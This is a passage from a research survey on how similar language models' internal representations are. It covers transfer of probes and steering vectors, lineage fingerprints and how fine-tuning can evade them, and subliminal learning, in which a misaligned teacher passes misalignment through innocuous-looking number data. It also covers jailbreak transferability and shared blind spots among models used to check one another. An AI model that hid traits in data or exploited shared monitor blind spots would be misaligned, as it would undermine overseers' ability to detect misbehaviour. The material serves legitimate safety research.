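The transformer scores higher with one optimizer, and Mamba-2 scores higher with the other. Someone comparing only one trained model of each kind could have attributed either result to architecture. The data affected the score more than the architecture or the optimizer did. Moving each text's numbers into a different text, so that they no longer fitted the surrounding words, cut the transformer's score from 85 to 29.

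Residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, had a clear effect. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed near chance despite having the most prominent periodic patterns. It learned usable patterns when the researchers added residual connections. All the successful designs have these connections, so they may matter more than the choice between attention and recurrence.

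In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024) compared 43 existing models from ten families. For each layer, they measured how strongly 12 features of a sentence, such as the type of relative clause, predict the distances between sentences. Release date and model family best explained which models had similar results, and architecture class added little. But each family has only one architecture, so architecture could explain little that family didn't already explain.

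Their individual examples are still suggestive. Among comparable layers from other model families, the closest to a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B was from Mamba-790M and the most distant was from Qwen3-4B, even though Qwen3 is a transformer like Pythia and Mamba is not. A plausible reason is that Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text. Gabriel and colleagues found Pythia closer to Qwen than to Mamba, but they compared final layers, averaged representations over tokens and used an earlier version of Qwen.

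### Diffusion models and the training objective

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 predicts the next token, LLaDA was trained with diffusion from the start, and Dream started from Qwen2.5 and was then trained with diffusion. The researchers measured how much each layer changes the direction of the hidden state. In LLaDA, the cosine similarity between consecutive layers' outputs stayed above 0.95 for the first 13 layers. Qwen had no such plateau, and Dream's profile closely followed Qwen's. LLaDA also kept 94% of its score on school mathematics when the researchers skipped six of its 32 layers, while Qwen kept 42% when they skipped four of its 28.

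Goel and colleagues attribute the plateau to diffusion training, but LLaDA and Qwen also come from different developers and were trained on different data. Dream and Qwen are a closer comparison, and the new objective changed the profile very little in that case. This suggests that the effects of a model's starting point can persist after its training objective changes. These profiles describe each model separately, layer by layer, so two models with the same profile could still arrange texts differently.

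Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, compared MDLM and SEDD, two 124-million-parameter diffusion models with the same architecture and data but different loss functions. The two models' sparse autoencoder features had an average cosine similarity of 0.08. MDLM's features were more similar to those of Dream (0.23) and LLaDA (0.15), two much larger models that use the same type of loss as MDLM. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training objective is the dominant influence on feature geometry.

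Three pairs of models are too few for that conclusion. The study also has no score for two copies of MDLM trained from different random starts, the kind of control that made Wang and colleagues' figures easy to interpret. If those copies also scored about 0.08, the loss function would not explain the result. Differences in how many features carry a property are easier to interpret because they don't require matching coordinates. SEDD spread sentiment over 2.6 times as many features as MDLM and formality over 2.2 times as many, while its features for topic were more concentrated. Changing the objective may therefore affect some properties and not others, though training new autoencoders might also change these numbers.

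### The task can matter more than the model

*Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* (Kim and Lee, 2026) compares 50 models from six families on three benchmarks: MMLU (many subjects), MedQA (medicine) and AGIEval (human exams). For each model and benchmark, Kim and Lee found the few directions that best separate correct from incorrect answers. They compared these directions using a similarity score that doesn't depend on the models' coordinates. On the same benchmark, unrelated models scored as high as 0.87, against about 0.001 for random directions. The directions for different benchmarks were nearly perpendicular.

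The random baseline is easy to beat because readouts for the same benchmark are trained on the same questions and answer key. Two accurate readouts must sort the answers in much the same way, even if the models represent the questions differently. A stricter baseline would train readouts for both models on the same scrambled answer key and measure how well they align.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also found a separation between benchmarks when it compared directions within each of five models. The directions for correct answers on science questions, biology questions and a truthfulness test never had a cosine similarity above 0.31 with one another. A probe that detects whether the model is right may therefore need retraining for each kind of question.

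Kim and Lee also suggest that benchmarks overlap when they make similar cognitive demands. Three benchmarks are too few to establish this, and *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) shows how such a claim can be mistaken. It trained a classifier to tell knowledge tasks from reasoning tasks by their hidden states. The classifier scored 0.80 when every task appeared in both the training and test data, but only 0.57 when whole tasks were held out, which was not significantly better than chance. It had mostly learned to recognise individual benchmarks, much as the shared space had captured arithmetic rather than Pythia's mistakes.

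### Which differences belong to the architecture?

The best-supported differences come from studies that changed or traced a particular component. In Jamba2, attention layers strengthen a single dominant direction. Mamba's convolution delays part of its pattern-copying by one token. Residual connections gave the LSTM usable number embeddings. Architecture probably also explains part of Mamba's lower agreement with transformers at the final layer, but the comparison used only one Mamba model and one way of averaging tokens, which is too little to determine how much.

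Architecture seems to affect most individual features little more than the random start does. That estimate comes from models with fewer than 200 million parameters, but larger matched pairs now exist. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compares the predictions of Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B, which come from the same family of training recipes. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the training curves and generated text of two training objectives at small scale, with identical data, training steps and optimizer. Measuring the geometry of such pairs, with several random starts for each design, would separate architecture from its usual confounds far better than adding more unrelated models.

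## Do probes and steering vectors carry over to another model?

A linear map between two models is usually enough to make a probe built for one work well on the other. Steering vectors tend to lose more of their effect when transferred this way. Probes and steering vectors also need different conversion rules, and using the wrong rule can make a good probe useless.

### A push and a reading

Suppose researchers have fitted maps in both directions between the hidden states of models A and B, written here as columns:

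h_B ≈ Mh_A + b and h_A ≈ Nh_B + c

Adding a steering vector δ to h_A changes the translated state from Mh_A + b to M(h_A + δ) + b, a difference of Mδ. To translate the steering vector, we therefore multiply it by M and leave out the constant b.

A probe w is a reading, which turns a hidden state of A into the number w·h_A. To get that number from a hidden state of B, we have to translate the state back into A's coordinates:

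w·h_A ≈ w·(Nh_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

So the probe for B is Nᵀw, the old probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. The last term is the same for every text, so it only shifts the threshold.

In a small example, model A's first number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and its second is 1 for long texts and −1 for short ones. Model B holds the same information but adds twice the second number to the first. M then has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and N has the rows (1, −2) and (0, 1). The probe rule turns model A's truth probe, (1, 0), into (1, −2), while applying M to it gives (1, 0).

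| Text | State in A | State in B | Reading with (1, −2) | Reading with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, short | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| True, long | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| False, short | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) | −1 | −3 |
| False, long | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

The wrong probe gives a long falsehood a higher reading than a short truth. Steering fails in the opposite case, when we convert a steering vector with the probe rule. Mapping the steering vector (1, 0) forward from model A to model B correctly gives (1, 0). Adding this in model B corresponds to raising truth by 1 in model A and leaving length alone. The probe rule gives (1, −2) instead, which corresponds to raising truth by 5 and lowering length by 2.

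The two rules differ only if the map stretches or skews the space, so for a rotation they give the same vector. Chen and colleagues followed both rules when they moved autoencoders between model sizes, because the encoder reads from the hidden states, as a probe does, and the decoder writes to them, as a steering vector does. The test of MATCHA translated one model's hidden states and applied the other model's probe to them, which is equivalent to the probe rule, at least when the map is linear.

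### Transfers in 2025

Several groups transferred steering vectors between models in 2025. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to align the concept vectors of different models. They report that the maps also worked for other concepts and that vectors from small models could steer larger ones.

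In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map without running any text through the models. They took 100,000 tokens and used least squares to predict one model's output-matrix vectors from another's. They then used the map to move steering vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy between models within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. This is a shortcut by the rules above, because output-matrix vectors are used to compute token scores from the hidden state, so a map fitted on them is strictly a map for probes. It suits steering vectors only to the extent that it resembles a rotation. Token vectors had much less in common across sizes of Gemma 2 than across sizes of Llama 3 or GPT-2.

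Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) give the most explicit theory in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map links the hidden states of some layer in one to those of some layer in the other. They suggest this is because both models draw on one universal set of features, which each compresses into its own smaller space. If the same features are active with the same strengths in both models, recovering them from one space and compressing them into the other is a linear operation.

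Bello and colleagues tested this by transferring steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The transferred vectors made the larger model mention dogs, write in capitals or continue in French. On multiple-choice questions about a model's dispositions, they shifted answers similarly to the 9B model's own vectors on most tasks. The transfer worked even though the researchers added the map's constant term to each steering vector, where it should cancel out.

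Their other evidence is much weaker. They tried to predict the 16,384 feature directions in an autoencoder for the 2B model from those in one for the 9B model, and they took a total error of about 114 as a sign of a close linear relationship. But if each direction has length 1, as is usual, predicting zero for every entry would give an error of only √16,384 = 128. The 9B directions have 3,584 entries each, and a regression on that many unrelated columns would explain 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the squared total by chance, leaving an error of 113. The map therefore did no better than chance, as expected, because the two autoencoders list their features in unrelated orders. The random matrices they used for comparison gave larger errors, but perhaps only because those matrices had larger entries.

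The hypothesis covers only models that share a tokenizer and training data, and Bello and colleagues leave open whether transfer works between model families. They also note that Oozeer and colleagues, who used a nonlinear map in concurrent work, got mixed or negative results with affine maps.

### The Fraunhofer comparison

These studies did not show whether probes carry over better than steering vectors, because most moved only steering vectors, and Chen and colleagues tested the two on different pairs of models. In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, moved both between the same three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used one layer in each model, slightly before the halfway point.

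They began by checking whether the best probe is also the best steering vector within a single model. For each concept, they computed a family of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ measures how texts with the same label vary. A small λ makes the direction avoid entries that vary for unrelated reasons. A very large λ gives back the mean difference. They compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount, so no vector could win just by disturbing the model more.

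For truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, probing worked best with a strong correction for unrelated variation, while steering worked best with a direction closer to the mean difference. On truthfulness, the probe with λ near its best value had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Model B in the small example shows why. Its mean difference between true and false statements points along (1, 0), which is the right direction for steering, but the best probe is (1, −2) because it has to subtract length.

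To transfer probes and steering vectors between models, the researchers fitted ridge-regression maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts without concept labels. They tested two concepts on all six ordered pairs of three models, for twelve comparisons. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUC of 0.97, a transferred probe that keeps 85% has an AUC of 0.90. Transferred mean-difference vectors kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, this share was smaller than the probe's.

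The table shows the share kept under the correct rule for each role and under the other one:

| Source → target, concept | Probe, correct rule | Probe, wrong rule | Steering, correct rule | Steering, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen, truthfulness | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama → Gemma, truthfulness | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma → Llama, truthfulness | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
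| Llama → Qwen, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Llama → Gemma, sentiment | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Gemma → Llama, sentiment | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Using the wrong rule does fairly little harm between Llama and Qwen but severe harm with Gemma, probably because Gemma's hidden states are stretched much more unevenly than the other two models'. A rotation, for which the rules are the same, transferred probes about as well as the ridge maps did in 10 of the 12 cases.

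The evidence that probes carry over better than steering vectors is only suggestive. Sadeghi and Becker decided beforehand to call 80% or more strong sharing and less than 50% weak sharing. By that rule, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive, usually because the steering result fell between the thresholds. One case showed strong sharing for the probe only, and two showed it for both the probe and the steering vector. The twelve cases also come from just three models, so one unusual model would affect most of them.

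Probe and steering results are also measured on different scales. AUC levels off near 1, so a probe can lose a third of the separation between its two groups of readings and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUC. Carried probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation, a larger share than steering kept in 9 of the 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness. A third concept, questions the model can't answer correctly, also suggests that probes carry over better. Carried probes kept 89% to 96% of their performance, while carried vectors produced 30% to 79% of the increase in "I don't know" answers on uncertain errors that the target's own vectors produced.

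Some of the steering loss may come from errors in the maps rather than differences between the models. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral texts but only 13% to 47% on the concept texts. Map errors may also hurt steering more than probing, because any error in a steering vector disturbs the model and uses up part of the permitted side effect, while an error in a probe matters only if texts vary in that direction. Poor fit can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, since the maps into Gemma fitted best but truthfulness vectors carried into Gemma kept the least of their effect.

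How strongly the target model is steered also depends on which vector is carried over. For sentiment, a direction partway between the best probe and the mean difference had a stronger effect than the mean difference in all six pairs. For truthfulness, the results were mixed.

### Anchor coordinates and the Gemma exception

The anchor study by Kim and Han, from May 2026, covers Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B. The method has four steps:

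1. Run 300 anchor prompts from 15 public benchmark sets through every model. Subtract each model's average hidden state and scale the results to length 1.
2. In each source model, compute the mean-difference direction for a behaviour from 100 pairs of examples, and describe it by its cosine similarity to each anchor.
3. Average these lists of 300 numbers over the source models.
4. In the target model, add up its own anchor vectors, each weighted by the matching number in the list. The result is a steering vector, and the target has needed no labelled examples.

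Step 4 amounts to a Procrustes map that also stretches some directions more than others. The carried-over vector therefore leans towards the directions along which the anchors vary most.

Across ten behaviours, directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between those four and Gemma. For detection, the researchers trained classifiers on the anchor coordinates of four models and tested them on the fifth. Averages for seven of the behaviours follow:

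| Contrast | Agreement among the four | Agreement with Gemma | Detection AUC, the four | Detection AUC, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Harmful requests | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Anger or joy | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Factual questions | 0.83 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
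| Scientific reasoning | 0.57 | −0.08 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

A classifier could have achieved the perfect scores on toxicity and mathematics by recognising the source of the text rather than the concept. The toxicity contrast compares online comments with news articles, and the mathematics contrast compares word problems from one benchmark with questions from another. Sentiment and emotion each use a single dataset for both sides, and their detection scores were lower, at 0.88 for sentiment and 0.77 for emotion.

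The same problem affects a harder test, in which a classifier had to identify which of the ten behaviours a prompt belonged to. It was right 83% of the time for the four models and 16% for Gemma, compared with 10% by chance. On some models it merged gender bias with racial bias, and Kim and Han conclude that the two share a region of the space. But these are also the only two behaviours whose examples come from the same benchmark.

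The agreement of 0.79 should also be compared with a stricter baseline than zero. Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise agreement between families, which raises the figure somewhat. Such cosines can also be well above zero by chance. When Sadeghi and Becker computed mean differences from shuffled labels and carried them over to the target model, the 95th percentile of the cosine with the target's real direction reached 0.66 in some cases.

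Gemma's low agreement may be due more to the use of mean differences than to Gemma's concepts. In the Fraunhofer study, Gemma 3's own mean difference was a poor probe, with an AUC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, because most of its length lay along directions unrelated to the concept. Sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet they had 72% and 70% of that vector's steering effect. When the researchers corrected for unrelated variation, the cosines rose to 0.50 and 0.64. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two studies used different generations of Gemma. Still, the Fraunhofer results show that a safety score based on angles between mean differences could mark a model as unusual for reasons unrelated to safety.

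Kim and Han steered Mistral with vectors carried over from another model. Going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one raised a sentiment score by 0.23 with the carried vector, 0.50 with Mistral's own and 0.07 with a random one. On a scale from joy to anger, the changes were 0.53, 1.17 and −0.12 respectively. The carried vectors thus had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own, at the low end of the Fraunhofer range.

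The method needs few anchors and source models. With Mistral as the target, 75 anchors gave nearly the same detection accuracy as 300, and two source models did about as well as four. A single source model also worked reasonably well, except when it was Gemma.

### Vectors for words

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compare how models' internal vectors affect their output. They use the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026. A small nudge to a hidden state passes through the remaining layers and slightly changes the score of every word. The lens averages this response over many texts to get a matrix J, the Jacobian, which gives the change in the final hidden state for any small nudge. If u is a word's vector in the output matrix, then

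v = Jᵀu

and the dot product of v with a nudge predicts how much the nudge will raise that word's score, at that position or later. Among nudges of a given length, one along v raises it most. These vectors are readings, so they follow the probe rule. Murphy and Brostow also add them to hidden states as steering vectors, and they carry them with rotations, for which the two rules agree.

They computed such vectors for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families and compared the families with debiased CKA. Agreement rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Vectors from the output matrix alone gave 0.64, so the layers aren't needed for much of the agreement. Keeping the trained output matrix but replacing the trained layers with random ones gave 0.57, so what the layers learn does add to the agreement. Gemma 3 was again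 the outlier, but a mild one, at 0.66 to 0.71.

Murphy and Brostow tested transfer with 17 of the models. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry over the vectors of 300 others. A push towards "dog" should have side effects, such as raising "puppy" more than "carburetor". If the transfer works, the carried vector should have the same side effects as the receiving model's own vector for "dog". Over about 2,500 other words, the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. An unconstrained linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78. The rotation therefore achieved 92% of the linear map's correlation. This figure compares patterns of side effects, so it doesn't mean the carried vector was 92% as strong.

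Nearly all of the linear map's advantage came from rescaling individual axes. Rescaling each model's space by its own covariance and then rotating gave 0.84 and 0.77. Ordinary hidden states did just as well as the Jacobian vectors in this test, with 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for a linear map.

These results look better than those for truthfulness partly because the task is easier. The rotation is trained on thousands of vectors of the same kind it will transfer, whereas the training data for the Fraunhofer maps included no texts about the concept. Murphy and Brostow also found that when they steered each model with its own vector for the same word, the side effects in different models were related but far from identical, with a correlation of about 0.45.

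Word vectors can also carry over from text to images. The researchers showed two dog photos side by side to Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They computed "elephant minus dog" in the text-only Llama 3.1 8B, rotated the resulting vector, and added it to the image tokens of one photo. Across this and similar swaps using vectors from four language models, Qwen3-VL-2B named the new object in the altered half 92% of the time, compared with under 0.1% without steering. The effect dropped to between 26% and 38% when they added the vectors to blank or unrelated images, so it depended partly on the original image.

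Qwen3-VL learned from pictures paired with text, which could explain the match. Transfer was much weaker in image classifiers that have never seen text, which are a stronger test. Rotated word vectors raised the odds of the intended category about twentyfold, but on a logarithmic scale this was only 23% of the increase from the classifier's own vectors. Two thirds of the rise also went to closely related categories, so a vector for one breed of dog mostly carried over as a vector for dogs in general.

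### A safety direction in image generators

*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, June 2026) transfers a safety direction from language models to image generators. The researchers computed the direction in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5-9B as the mean difference between the vectors for safe and unsafe image descriptions, using 1,000 matched pairs. They then used about 27,000 harmless texts to fit maps from the language models to each generator's text encoder, the part that turns a description into vectors. A map fitted only on harmless text can arbitrarily shrink or enlarge the safety direction, so they reset the direction's length using the typical size of harmless texts' vectors in the language model and the text encoder. Steering was weaker without this step.

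They then generated images from 4,703 prompts known to produce inappropriate content and used two automatic detectors to flag the unsafe ones. They measured image distortion by FID, the statistical distance between images made from harmless captions and a reference set, where lower is better. The carried directions in the table come from Llama.

| Vector added | Flux1-Schnell: unsafe | Distortion | Qwen-Image: unsafe | Distortion | Z-Image-Turbo: unsafe | Distortion |
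|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 29.2 | 38.4% | 31.5 | 30.4% | 31.7 |
| Random | 28.1% | 31.8 | 22.2% | 42.1 | 17.1% | 45.8 |
| Generator's own direction | 8.5% | 35.3 | 16.3% | 34.6 | 9.1% | 42.1 |
| Carried by ridge regression | 11.0% | 35.5 | 17.1% | 33.9 | 10.5% | 42.2 |
| Carried by a rotation | 3.8% | 34.4 | 8.7% | 43.1 | 0.2% | 73.5 |

The ridge results are convincing because the carried direction did almost as well as the generator's own, with the same loss of image quality, even though it was obtained without running any unsafe prompts through the generator. The rotation's lower unsafe rates are less convincing. On Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, even a random vector cut the unsafe rate by over 40%, so damage to the images explains part of any reduction on those models. The rotation more than doubled distortion on Z-Image-Turbo, and the detectors may have found so little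 unsafe content because the images were less recognisable. The carried directions also worked in a video generator, but the drop that Poppi and colleagues quote, from about 75% unsafe to 7%, starts from a model steered towards unsafe content rather than from the unmodified one.

The transfer is also a shorter step than "from language to images" suggests, because all these text encoders are themselves language models. The paired descriptions differ in what they depict. In one pair, for example, the first describes a man lying still on a pavement and the second describes a bloodied corpse. The direction could therefore encode gore and nudity without encoding any judgement that they are unacceptable. If so, the models share the meaning of the descriptions, and the safety benefit comes from the researchers' choice to subtract the direction.

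## What does similarity reveal about shared origin and shared risk?

Some developers have presented a language model as their own when they had fine-tuned someone else's. Comparing the models' weights can expose this, but the developer can hide the resemblance by reordering the model's units, which leaves its outputs unchanged, or by pruning the network (cutting parts out) and retraining it. Reordering doesn't affect CKA, which can also compare models of different widths, so several groups have used it to build lineage tests, or fingerprints.

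### Fingerprints from hidden states

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the original model and the suspect the same 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. It then uses uncorrected CKA to compare the last token's hidden states at layer 18 of each model. With Llama 2 7B as the original, models derived from it scored 0.997 on average and unrelated models 0.22. Even Llemma, a descendant trained on a further 700 billion tokens, scored 0.996.

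With only 200 texts, models this wide can get a high uncorrected CKA by chance. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured this effect by debiasing the score. In REEF's set-up, using the base and chat versions of seven newer models, debiasing lowered the average only from 0.72 to 0.65 for unrelated pairs, and from 0.84 to 0.80 for base–chat pairs. Most of the similarity between unrelated models is therefore real, and it makes the fingerprint unreliable. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B, for example, was closer to Qwen2.5-7B (0.685), with which it shares no weights, than to its own chat version (0.674).

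REEF may have found such low scores for unrelated models simply because Llama 2 is an easy case. Tang, Wu and colleagues also got at least 0.995 for Llama 2's fine-tuned descendants, which supports that part of REEF's result. But they got between 0.42 and 0.999 for six pruned descendants, where REEF had reported at least 0.93.

The score still gives some information about lineage. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to rank candidate sources instead of applying a fixed cut-off. The correct source ranked first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21, with an AUC of about 0.95 to 0.97. This is accurate enough to produce a shortlist of likely sources, but not to establish which one is the actual source.

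Tang, Wu and colleagues also replaced the seven base models' weights with random ones, and the average debiased CKA between the models fell from 0.69 to 0.46. This conflicts with Usama and Chang's finding that untrained networks are more alike than trained ones. Debiasing alone can't explain the conflict, because their neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. Whether training makes models more alike is less settled than either study suggests.

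### Comparing how the hidden state changes

The alternative that Tang, Wu and colleagues propose, TrFP, measures how far each layer moves the hidden state. For one text, let h₀ be the last token's vector before the first layer and hₗ its vector after l layers. TrFP records three numbers for the layer that turns hₗ into hₗ₊₁:

- the size of the layer's update relative to its input, ρₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖/‖hₗ‖
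- the change in that ratio since the previous layer, ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁
- the total distance from the start, ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖

It subtracts each layer's average over the texts and rescales the three kinds of number so that none dominates. It then pairs the two models' layers by relative depth, computes the cosine similarity between their three numbers for each text, and averages the results. Rotating or reordering a model's coordinates doesn't change these lengths, so it can't hide that the model is a copy.

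The main test used 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a match:

| Method | What it compares | Average, related pairs | Average, unrelated pairs | Related pairs matched | Unrelated pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | weights | 0.91 | 0.03 | 92% | 100% |
| ICS | combinations of weights that ignore reordering | 0.93 | 0.003 | 94% | 100% |
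| REEF | hidden states, by CKA | 0.89 | 0.73 | 100% | 0% |
| TrFP | layer-by-layer changes | 0.89 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |

The cut-off of 0.5 exaggerates some of these differences. REEF's 0% would improve with a higher cut-off, and the weight-based methods might match more related pairs with a lower one. The 672 unrelated pairs come from only 21 combinations of families, so TrFP's perfect record is weaker evidence than it would be if the pairs were independent.

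TrFP holds up well when someone alters the model. Its score was at least 0.88 for the pruned Llama 2 models and about 0.8 for a merged model compared with its sources. Someone who fine-tuned a model to evade the test could push the score close to −1 on texts they chose, but it stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private texts. The owner therefore has to keep those texts secret.

### Subliminal learning

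Shared weights matter for safety because they can let one model pass traits to another through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who first described this effect in 2025, call it subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). They told a "teacher", GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%.

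Harmful traits can spread this way too. Another teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Its student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of aligned teachers.

Traits did not pass reliably between different models. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Let t be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that says how each output responds to each weight. The change t then shifts the teacher's outputs by about Jt. If a student with the same starting weights imitates those outputs by minimising squared error, its first training step is proportional to JᵀJt. The dot product of that step with t is proportional to

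t · (JᵀJt) = ‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

so the student cannot move away from the teacher, whatever the training texts are about. A student with different weights has a different matrix, K, and t · (KᵀJt) can be negative. The theorem only covers a single small step, while real fine-tuning takes thousands.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on hidden states. A prompt about loving owls acts much like a steering vector added to the teacher, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers installs a similar vector in the student. The vector makes the model talk about owls, but it also has side effects that depend on the model, such as making certain numbers more likely. Steering OLMo 3 with its own vectors for ten traits made it worse, on average, at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same traits. Two models could therefore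 have matching owl directions that a linear map can translate between, and still be unable to pass the trait through numbers.

How much of a teacher's trait passes to the student also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts each update to a few directions, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this because they found that full fine-tuning also transmits the trait, but needs far more data. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, the most restricted LoRA student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%.

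The most careful test of what teacher and student must share is by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Most of their experiments used versions of Pythia-160M that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted how often a student of an animal-loving teacher preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did:

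| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer does not require any single shared property, since some occurred in every condition, even between Pythia and OLMo. But sharing the finished model makes a very large difference. The last column overstates transfer in the lower rows, because it leaves out all the runs in which transfer failed.

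Pythia models trained from different random starts have quite similar geometry, as Shi and colleagues found with a larger size. If similar geometry were enough for subliminal learning, the lower rows should look more like the top one. This evidence is indirect because none of these studies measured both representational similarity and transfer on the same pairs of models. Skills seem to follow the same pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A Nemotron model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

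When Tang, Anand and Paulo trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, teacher-student pairs with shared weights no longer did better overall than other pairs. These probabilities include those of the animal names themselves, and removing the names from the training signal sharply reduced transfer in a related experiment. The trait is much less hidden in this kind of data, which may be why other models can learn it.

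Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave. A lineage test could help, though it might miss some cases. In experiments with small image networks, traits also passed between networks with different starting weights if the researchers had first trained one to imitate the other.

### Shared weaknesses

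Models with no common ancestor can still fail in the same ways. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (ICLR 2026) reports that among 20 open-weight models, those with more similar representations tend to share vulnerabilities.

Shared blind spots are a problem for anyone who uses several models to check one another. Suppose three models each miss 10% of harmful outputs. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same output only 0.1% of the time. If half of each model's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they all miss at least 5% of harmful outputs, and adding a fourth model with the same blind spot won't bring that below 5%.

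Choosing checkers from different families should reduce shared errors, but a similarity score doesn't measure by how much. Usama and Chang found that models' representations were generally more alike on problems that most of the models got wrong, so a score computed on ordinary text could overstate how independent the checkers are on hard problems, where independence matters most. It is safer to count how often the checkers miss the same cases.

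### Do similar models cooperate better?

Potter and colleagues used their CKA scores to study what happens when two models interact. They had 23 models play four cooperative games in all 276 possible pairings, including each model with itself. The table shows how much the outcome improved as similarity on Wikipedia text rose from 0 to 1, after allowing for each model's own tendencies:

| Game | What the two models do | Change in outcome |
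|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | one gives a one-word hint and the other guesses the word | +88% |
| Public goods | both pay into a pot, which grows by 30% and is split equally | +35% |
| Divide a dollar | both name a share, and get nothing if the total exceeds a dollar | +30% |
| Number guessing | both try to pick two thirds of the average of their numbers | +4.5% |

Real pairs of models do not span the full similarity range from 0 to 1. The gain in word guessing between the least and most similar pairs was 66%. The public-goods result is notable because each dollar a model pays in returns only 65 cents to it, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

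In four writing tasks, more similar pairs of models produced fewer distinct answers after brainstorming together, with no clear change in quality. For haiku, the number of distinct answers out of ten fell by 3.4 as similarity rose from 0 to 1.

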